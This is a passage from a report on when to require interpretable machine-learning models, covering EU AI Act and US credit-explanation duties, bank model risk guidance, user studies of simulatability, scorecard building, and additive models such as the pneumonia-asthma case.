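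Lawyers disagree about whether the right to an explanation covers systems exempted under Article 6(3). That article takes some systems out of the high-risk category even though Annex III lists their use, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most commentators think the exemption also removes the right, since Article 86 requires a high-risk system. The objection is that deployers could then escape the duty to explain by claiming that the system played only a minor part. Wendehorst and Dorffner take a middle position. They accept that there is no right to an explanation if the provider's system is exempt, but hold that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty by saying that it used the system only in a minor way. This seems the most workable reading, because the exemption then depends on the system's intended purpose,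 not on the bank's account of a disputed refusal.

The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Yet it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the bank must explain its refusal now because Annex III already lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

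A transitional clause strengthens the bank's case. If a high-risk system was already in service before the new Chapter III date, Article 111(2), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, applies the Act to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that introduced its scoring system in 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86 will not bind it until it redesigns the system. The amended text does not settle whether that is correct. A bank that already explains automated refusals under the GDPR would lose little by explaining reviewed refusals too.

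### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, applied the duty to machine learning in 2022. Its press release said that lenders must give specific and accurate explanations even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The accompanying circular put pressure on lenders to avoid some opaque models. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), using a model may violate the ECOA if it is so complex that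 the lender cannot state why it refused someone. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the Bureau's sample forms if it was not the real reason.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in its 2 April 2026 update.

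A lender might conclude from the withdrawal that the Bureau has abandoned its view of complex models. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, instead cites its own paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance in its library entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The Bureau's stated grounds do not settle whether it has changed its view. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises them, unlawful guidance deserves no reliance, and lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. The Bureau could therefore have withdrawn a document without thinking that its reading of the law was wrong.

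The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but did not amend the Act or Regulation B, so it affects the choice of model less than it may seem. Whatever the circulars' status, a lender that cannot identify its reasons still cannot state them. It is now less certain how strictly the Bureau will judge vague or approximate reasons, and state authorities and courts may take a different view from the Bureau's present leadership.

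The lender's duty to explain a refusal requires faithful reasons for that one decision. An interpretable model can supply these directly, while a lender with an opaque model has to show that its post-hoc explanations identify the factors that actually led to the refusal. The duty does not require the applicant or anyone at the bank to be able to recompute the score.

However, US reasons and EU explanations are not interchangeable. Suppose a scorecard requires 600 points and an applicant has 590. Compared with the best possible answers, the applicant lost 60 points for a short credit history and 20 for a modest income. Moving up one income band would add 20 points, enough to get the loan. A lender in the EU could truthfully tell the applicant how much more income would have changed the result. A US notice that mentioned only income would omit the short credit history, which lost the applicant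 three times as many points. A lender operating in both places should test its explanations against each duty separately.

### Model risk guidance for US banks

Bank supervisors worry instead that a bank may lose money or misjudge its risks by relying on a bad model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced their guidance on this subject, known since 2011 as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. In the bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

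SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, in the part on validating a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions make sense. The agencies say that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, while alternatives such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They do not define interpretability measures or favour them over benchmarking. A bank could inspect the curves of a generalized additive model, apply post-hoc scores to a tree ensemble, or compare the ensemble's outputs with those of a simpler model. Of these options, only inspecting the curves relies on decomposability.

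Other passages give simpler models a modest advantage. The agencies state that inherent risk rises with a model's complexity, and they expect more rigorous testing of complex and important models. They also recommend that banks understand the design of vendors' models and the data used to develop them, though they acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. A bank could test the results of a formula whose inputs have no names, like the vendor's model in the first section, but would struggle to judge its design. This gives the bank an incentive to obtain more information, but it may instead rely more heavily on monitoring and outcome analysis.

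The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not complying with it. In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Supervisors could therefore still act against a bank that ignores the guidance and then suffers large losses from a model nobody had examined, and the bank must comply with the ECOA in any case.

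The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with significant model risk may also need it. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A scorecard whose points come from a regression counts as a model under the guidance, but a checklist that staff drew up from habit may not. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), though banks remain responsible for controlling them through their general risk management. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of these systems.

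### Medical devices

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published non-binding joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators use "transparency" to mean how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device, such as its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. In this report's terms, that is mainly disclosure. Because the definition includes logic only when it is available, the principles allow for opaque devices, provided that clinicians and patients receive the information they need to use them safely.

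From August 2028, Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will add a duty to make the outputs of high-risk medical AI interpretable to deployers. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III, so a device does not qualify merely because medical device law covers it. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients. A patient whom such a system ranks as less urgent could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient with an AI-assisted scan would lack.

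### From duty to property

All of these texts let the vendor or bank choose its model, but one that chooses an opaque model has the extra burden of showing that its explanations are faithful. None of these laws requires staff to recompute scores by hand, so a team that wants this should justify it by its target use case.

The table shows the least demanding properties that appear to satisfy each duty. The last column lists evidence that would help an organisation defend its choice, including some that the texts do not require it to keep.

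| Duty | Audience | Minimum property | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Faithful and plain explanation of the decision, including which personal data it used | Inputs, model version, explanation sent, checks that it matches the model, and a technical record for the authority or court |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products) | Deployer and its staff | Interpretable output, through the model's form or a post-hoc explanation | Instructions for use, Annex IV file with trade-offs, and tests of whether staff interpret outputs correctly |
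| AI Act, Article 86 (start date open to argument) | Person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III | Case-level explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | System output, what staff did with it, their reasons, and the explanation sent |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Applicant refused credit | Specific and faithful case-level reasons | Notice, inputs, model version, and checks that the stated reasons were the principal ones |
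| SR 26-2 (not enforceable in itself) | The bank's validators and its supervisors | None prescribed; interpretability measures are one way to assess soundness | Design choices, validation results, known limitations, and monitoring reports |
| US, Canadian and UK device principles (not binding) | Clinicians, patients and others who rely on the device | Disclosure, including the device's logic when available | Intended use, performance results, limitations, and the information given to users |

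## When to require simulatability

A model has to be simulatable if people will have to work out its output themselves. Few users of a deployed model do this, because software computes the score. Requiring simulatability also rules out most kinds of model, so a team should require it only for specific tasks, and limit the model to a size that the people doing those tasks have shown they can work through.

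### Tasks that require working out the output

The need for simulatability is clearest when people have to work without a computer, as a nurse does during a computer failure or a field worker does when applying a decision rule from memory.

A person may also need to check a score that somebody else computed. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine-learning tool. The lawyer may want to verify the score and argue about how much it would change if a fact about the client were slightly different. A computer could do the calculations for both if the lawyer had a copy of the model. The case for simulatability is therefore strongest where the person checking cannot run the software or has reason to doubt whoever runs it.

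Recomputing a score tests only the arithmetic. If the file records two earlier arrests when there was one, a lawyer who recomputes the score will get the same wrong result as the software. Most people who contest a decision object to the facts or to the rule, and they need to recompute the score only if they dispute the score itself. CK, the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, partly did, because the score she received did not fit the decision to refuse her.

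### Counting operations

To set a size limit, a team needs something to count. Slack and colleagues count the operations a program performs when it runs the model on one input. In their example, a decision tree has two inputs, *a* and *b*. For *a* = −80 and *b* = 200, the path through the tree has five questions and takes 17 operations. For *a* = −64 and *b* = 115, it has ten questions and takes 32. At each question, the program reads a value, checks whether it has reached an end point and makes a comparison. The end point adds a reading and a check, so a path of *d* questions takes 3*d* + 2 operations.

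One tree can therefore require almost twice as much work for one case as for another. The limit should apply to the longest path, because a limit on the average path would leave some cases that staff cannot finish in time.

Slack and colleagues then tested whether people could carry out the calculations. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had given full effort. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in its hidden layer. The regression and the network came as worksheets with blanks for the intermediate results. The data were artificial and the inputs were labelled with letters, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants first worked out a yes-or-no output, then said what it would be after a small change to one input, this time without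 blanks for the calculation.

| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Participants did better with the trees than with the regression or the network. On the first question, the regression had no significant advantage over the network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar. On the second, answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network.

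These percentages include lucky guesses. If everyone who couldn't work through the tree guessed, and half of them guessed correctly, only about 54% of participants worked through it. The same assumption gives about 27% for the regression. Training and familiar inputs would probably help, but a ward that needs the correct total in 19 cases out of 20 cannot assume its staff will achieve this with a small tree or a regression just because textbooks call these models interpretable.

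The trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but only the networks were that large, so people may have struggled because of the form of the model rather than its size. A limit of 100 operations would be far too high for a tree, because it would allow a path of 32 questions.

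### What makes a small model slow to use

The operation count treats every step as equally hard, but some steps take people much longer than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured such differences for sets of if-then rules. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments. Of these 900 people, 367 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on a single question.

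The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check one the researchers supplied, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer. Lage and colleagues varied the number of rules, the length of their conclusions, the number of newly defined concepts and how often a condition recurred.

Each new concept added about six seconds to the response time. Each extra line added about one second and each extra term in the conclusions about two, but these effects were significant in only one of the two settings (food or medicine). Repeating a condition had no significant effect. Participants responded 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept every time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. Developers who tidy up a rule set by naming recurring combinations may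 therefore make it slower to follow.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder rule sets. In their pilot studies, time pressure led to much lower accuracy. They also excluded people who could not do the practice questions. The result therefore does not mean that a nurse with one minute can use a complex rule set as accurately as a simple one.

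Speed and accuracy also depended on the task. Compared with producing an answer, verifying a supplied one took about 4 to 16 seconds longer. Judging the effect of a change took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, and people made more mistakes on it. Arguing about what would have changed the score is therefore probably the harder of the defence lawyer's two tasks, so a team that wants to support it should test it separately.

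For formulas, the kind of operation matters more than the length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz in which people estimated the outputs of formulas or described their behaviour. They combined the share of correct answers with people's stated confidence and fitted the result to features of the formulas:

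score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5*n*ₒ − 3.4*n*ₐ − 4.5*n*꜀

Here ℓ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, *n*ₒ is the number of operations, *n*ₐ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, and *n*꜀ is the number of places where one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to another. Adding a constant to a formula introduces one operation and one number, so it lowers the score by 0.9, while taking a sine lowers it by 4.1. The fit explains only about half of the variation, but it supports the precaution that developers should replace any exponential or logarithm a model needs with a printed table.

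### Setting the limit

The team first has to decide whether to limit the size of one computation or of the whole model. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, measure the simplicity of a rule-based model by adding up the conditions in all its rules. The balanced tree from the first section, ten questions deep, becomes 1,024 rules with ten conditions each, or 10,240 in total. It would far exceed an auditor's limit on total conditions but might meet a nurse's limit on the length of one path.

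Neither measure comes with a threshold. Margot and Luta suggest surveying people about the largest rule set they would be willing to use. Such a survey measures patience, and people may accept a rule set that they then apply wrongly. A safer method is to build versions of several sizes and test them on a sample of the intended users, with the time and aids they will have at work. The team can then keep the largest version that meets the error rate in the target use case. The operation count and the timings from Lage and colleagues can help the team decide which versions to try.

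The written requirement should state the limit in terms a developer can build into the training procedure, such as "at most six items, whole-number points from 0 to 5, no defined terms the reader has to look up, and a printed table for the risk."

### Building a model within the limit

Suppose a lender makes a scorecard in the traditional way, by rounding the weights of a logistic regression. In this example, which uses invented figures, the regression has three yes-or-no inputs and a constant of −2.9.

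| Item | Weight in the regression | Rounded directly | Doubled, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Uses more than 80% of available credit | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Less than two years in current job | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Direct rounding removes the third item and makes the other two look equally important. If the lender doubles the weights first, all three items survive in roughly the right proportions. The constant becomes −5.8, which rounds to −6, so the risk is 1/(1 + exp(−(points − 6)/2)). The lender calculates this once for every total and prints the results:

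| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% |

An applicant who missed a payment last spring, uses 40% of their credit and started their job eight months ago gets 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 points, which the table converts to a risk of 27%. The original regression gives 25%. Direct rounding, with the constant rounded to −3, would have given only 12%. The directly rounded card is just as easy to use, but it seriously understates this applicant's risk.

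RiskSLIM, a newer method by Ustun and Rudin, searches for the best scorecard that meets the developer's constraints. These can include a size limit and rules such as "a missed payment must never lower the risk". To save time, the search discards whole groups of cards once it can prove that none of them would beat the best card found so far, but it can still take very long when there are many candidate inputs.

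FasterRisk (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is faster because it does not prove that its solution is optimal. It finds many small sets of inputs that predict almost equally well, multiplies each set of weights by a range of factors, and then rounds the weights one at a time to keep the error low. Doubling the weights in the example is a crude version of this scaling. The method produces a collection of cards, and the team can choose the one whose items its staff find easiest to read off a file.

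Methods for optimal sparse trees usually minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each end point. With a penalty of 0.01, the tree gains another end point only if doing so corrects more than 1% of the training cases. The penalty keeps the tree small but can still allow one long path, so a team that cares about how long a person takes to work through each case should also limit the depth.

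### Whether simulating a model helps people use it

Teams often also want a simulatable model because people who can predict what it will do should know when to follow it and when to overrule it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Everyone saw the same flats, all eight facts about each flat and, on the flats used to compare all the groups, the same rounded predictions. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-input model was

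price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model values a flat with one bathroom and 788 square feet at $350,000 + $788,000 − $260,000 = $878,000. It does not use the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,516,000. The researchers invented this second flat to see who would notice that the price was far too high.

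In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve new ones, the last two of which were unusual. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats on their own before they learned about the model, and then revised their estimates.

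The table converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations, which measure how much participants differ from one another. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Comparison | Experiment | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Two inputs with visible weights, against the other three versions | 1 | 0.88 lower | < 0.001 |
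| | | 2 | 0.98 lower | < 0.001 |
| Distance from the model's prediction on typical flats | Two inputs with visible weights, against eight with hidden weights | 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| | | 2 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| | | 3 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Correction of the price of the three-bathroom flat | Visible weights, against hidden weights | 1 | 0.19 smaller | 0.003 |
| | | 2 | 0.34 smaller | < 0.001 |
| | | 3 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

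People simulated the small model with visible weights much better than any other version. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on typical flats, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A team that only asked users how they felt about the model would have wrongly concluded that they followed it more.

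Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model's mistake, though the effect was small relative to the predicted prices. In the first experiment, the statistics imply that people who saw the weights stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction of $1.5 million. In the second, the gap was about $6,700 on a prediction of $150,000. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the corrections did not differ significantly. Even so, these results contradict the usual expectation that people who can see how a model works are better at catching its errors.

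In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst at simulating it, strayed furthest from its predictions on typical flats and made the least accurate estimates. Publishing the weights of a model too large to simulate may therefore be worse for its users than hiding them.

### The information-overload account

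Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed errors. People who see a display full of numbers may overlook something odd about the case itself. They may also anchor on a number they have just given. In the first two experiments, participants who could simulate the model well had just written down the model's inflated price. Those who couldn't see the weights had written down a lower figure, because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants looked back at their own earlier estimates, and the harm disappeared.

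The fourth experiment was meant to separate the two reasons. Its 800 participants saw only the two-input model and were no longer asked to guess its prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. The harm appeared again, at 0.37 standard deviations for the three-bathroom flat and 0.35 for an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Anchoring on a guess therefore can't be the whole explanation.

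Half of the participants also saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should consider. With this warning, the difference between showing and hiding the model's weights vanished for the first flat and shrank to a non-significant 0.16 for the second. People who saw the warning also corrected the model more than those who did not.

This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. The warning tells people what to look for, so it would help no matter why they had missed it, and nobody measured where participants directed their attention. A formula with two weights and a constant also seems unlikely to overload people, and if it does, making the model smaller will not solve the problem.

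Although the explanation is less certain than the practical lesson, a team that wants people to catch errors should flag unusual cases, which it can also do for an opaque model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose having users make their own estimate first and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. Their third experiment gives some support to having users estimate first, but it differed from the other experiments in several ways, and they did not test hiding the workings.

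### From lay people to professionals

The participants were crowd workers who earned between $1 and $2.50 regardless of how well they answered. An experienced valuer would probably notice a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, whether or not the screen showed the model's weights. Professionals are also accountable for their decisions and see many more cases. The harm may therefore differ in size for loan officers or doctors, or may not occur at all.

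Expertise does not reliably protect users, however. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021 version) cites research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and misused them. One of these tools displayed generalized additive models, which are interpretable by design. A loan officer with forty files to finish may also have less attention for each one than a study participant assessing twelve flats.

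The second experiment replicated the first, but the same team ran it on the same platform. The data and code are public in Foroughp's repository, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, so others can check the analysis. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with professionals working in their own field. Until one does, a bank should test its own staff rather than assume that a simulatable model will help them catch errors.

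The experiments do not count against requiring simulatability where people need to simulate the model. The small model with visible weights was by far the easiest to predict, and people who used it priced typical flats much better than people with no model. The weights also helped the researchers, who could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and so knew which flats it would misprice. Developers can get this benefit before launch, and it comes from decomposability, because it depends on understanding one part of the model.

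### Signs that the requirement is wrong

The clearest warning sign is that the developer drops useful inputs only to meet the size limit. Besides any loss of accuracy, staff will then know relevant facts that the model leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues connect this to the "broken leg problem". A model may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that this person has just broken a leg should disregard the prediction. If a lender cuts recent job loss from its card to save a line, its officers will have to adjust the score by judgement whenever an applicant has recently lost a job, and the lender will no longer have a rule that anyone can recompute.

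A developer can also meet the limit without making the model simpler, by moving the complexity elsewhere. A card might have only four lines because one of them is "unstable finances", which a separate page defines by five conditions. Based on the timings Lage and colleagues reported, this may slow people down more than extra lines would. Or one line might be a fraud score from a neural network. Staff can still add up the points, but they can't calculate the fraud score, the most important input, themselves.

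The team should also ask when anyone last calculated a score by hand. Requiring simulatability restricts the model without helping anyone if the software always computes the score, the staff have never practised calculating it themselves, and no outsider has the right or the means to check it. The same is true if the aim is to find implausible effects or to give applicants reasons, because a model too large to recompute by hand may still have parts that a person can examine one at a time.

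## When to require decomposability or a transparent training procedure

A team should require decomposability when somebody has to find and repair a wrong part of a model that is too large to run by hand. For example, an engineer who suspects that a credit model handles short employment histories badly has to see how the model uses employment history, judge whether that makes sense, and correct it without disturbing the rest, but she does not need to recompute anyone's score. A team should require a transparent training procedure, or algorithmic transparency, when somebody has to answer for a model that has not been trained yet, such as one due next month.

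### Additive models with pairwise terms

Generalized additive models suit this kind of work. With pairwise terms, they have the form

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β₀* + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where E[*y*] is the expected outcome, such as a patient's probability of dying, and *β₀* is a constant. Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one input. Each *fᵢⱼ* covers a pair of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a reviewer can plot it as a heat map. The link function *g* sets the scale on which the terms add up. For probabilities this is usually the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

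In a model of deaths from pneumonia, for example, the constant is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term were zero, a patient with both would have a total of −0.85 and a risk of 30%. A doctor can judge whether the age curve alone is plausible, even though adding up dozens of such terms at a bedside would be impractical.

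Explainable boosting machines are a popular way to fit these models. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, published the first implementation, and Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the training step by step:

1. The program sorts the values of each numerical input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases, and sets every curve to zero.
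2. It grows a shallow decision tree that may use only the first input. The tree predicts the residuals, meaning the part of the outcome that the model does not yet account for.
3. It multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result to the first input's curve.
4. It recalculates the residuals, does the same for the next input, and returns to the first input after the last one. It repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

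Suppose a simplified model adds up percentages directly, and borrowers under 30 default 8 percentage points more often than average. The first tree for age raises the curve for this group by only 0.08 points. With 7.92 points left to explain, the second tree adds slightly less. If no other input explains the gap, the curve reaches 7.6 points after 300 cycles.

The slow rotation matters when inputs overlap. If most borrowers under 30 also have short credit histories, training updates the curves for age and credit history in turn, which splits the 8 points between them. In ordinary boosting, each tree uses whichever input helps most at that step, so one of two similar inputs may get nearly all the points.

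After fitting a curve for each input, the program ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps the best few. It also repeats the training on random resamples of the data and averages the results. The spread between the repetitions gives each curve error bars, so a reviewer can see where there were too few cases to trust its shape.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known evidence for decomposability comes from a project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient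 who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance.)

Another team member's method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

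The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, for instance by retraining them without that input. They rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else the models had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

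Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had 56 terms, ten of them pairwise, and the same asthma effect appeared in one of the plots. They describe how an expert can repair this by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The training procedure shifts every term to average zero over the training patients, so removing one does not change the overall level of the predictions.

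The plots also showed faults that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps again because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated rates in that range as normal, and the database stored them as 0.

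On this dataset the additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 to 0.849 of two tree ensembles and the 0.843 of logistic regression. However, the evidence that an edit to the model is right has to come from medical knowledge, not from this score. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care as the training patients, so a model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous may do slightly worse on them.

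The case shows that experts can find dangerous effects this way, but not how often they do. Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem and did not test whether doctors who had never heard of it would notice it in the plot. They were also suspicious of the lung disease and chest pain effects but did not establish their cause.

Their second model shows how size limits the method. It predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days and had more than 4,000 terms. Reviewing 4,000 terms at two minutes each would take over 130 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by importance and looked at the largest ones for individual patients. This explains a prediction well, but a harmful term that affects few patients could stay far down the list. A team that needs a complete review should therefore limit the number of terms, just as it would limit the length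 of a scorecard.

Tools now exist for making such repairs. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets a user redraw one curve and see the effect on the model's predictions, and calls it the first system of its kind. For wind farm control, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate boosting model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if the final model is less accurate. Because an edit can change decisions about thousands of people, the team should record who made it and on what evidence.

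### Inputs that mean something

An expert can judge a curve only if she knows what its horizontal axis measures. Inputs derived from hospital diagnoses can easily fail this condition. The American version of the international classification of diseases has about 70,000 codes, too many for most models to give each its own input. A developer can sort the codes into clinical groups and record whether the patient has any diagnosis in each, or use an embedding, which turns each code into a list of numbers so that related diseases get similar lists. One such embedding, ICD2Vec, uses 1,024 numbers per code, none of which has a medical meaning. A logistic regression on these numbers would have a unique solution, but no doctor could assess its 1,024 weights.

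Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, try to combine the two. They choose a typical code, called an anchor, for each clinical group and use the embedding to measure how similar each of a patient's codes is to every anchor. For each code, they rescale the similarities so that the closest anchor gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. The patient's value for a group is the highest score that any of their codes has for that group's anchor. In tests on two hospital datasets, most versions of the method predicted about as well as the embedding, and every input had a name such as "respiratory failure".

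The name can still mislead. Suppose that a patient has two diagnoses and that there are only three groups:

| | Heart | Lung | Kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code, similarity | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| First code, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second code, similarity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second code, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patient's value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The patient gets 0.5 for lung disease without having a lung diagnosis. The second code resembles none of the groups closely, yet after rescaling it counts as much towards "heart" as the first. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a value is neither a probability of having the disease nor a measure of its severity. A doctor who reads "lung: 0.5" on a plot may well mistake it for either. A specification should therefore require that reviewers can say what a high value of each input implies about the patient, which is stricter than requiring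 each input to have a readable label.

Raw inputs can also be a poor choice of features. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* describes a simple task, detecting whether TATA occurs in a stretch of DNA. An ordinary decision tree tests one position at a time. Each test is clear, but the tree has to grow deep to fit the training data and still does badly on new sequences. The paper's method tests named properties of the sequence, such as the percentage of G and C in the first 20 positions, so one test can cover many positions.

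### How a correct part can mislead

Even when every input has a clear meaning, the effect of a part depends on which other inputs the model includes. Invented figures can illustrate Lipton's example of vaccination and flu from the first section. In a population of 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, vaccination halves the risk of flu in both groups, but the old are at higher risk and more of them are vaccinated.

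| | Vaccinated | Of these, with flu | Not vaccinated | Of these, with flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

A logistic regression whose only input is vaccination gives vaccination a weight of about +0.17, so it appears to raise the risk of illness. If the developer adds age as an input, the weight becomes about −0.8. Both models describe the data correctly. The first would be acceptable for estimating how many people in a vaccinated group will fall ill, but dangerous for deciding whom to vaccinate. A reviewer who sees an implausible sign should first check which inputs the model leaves out, because reversing the sign by hand would only hide the omission.

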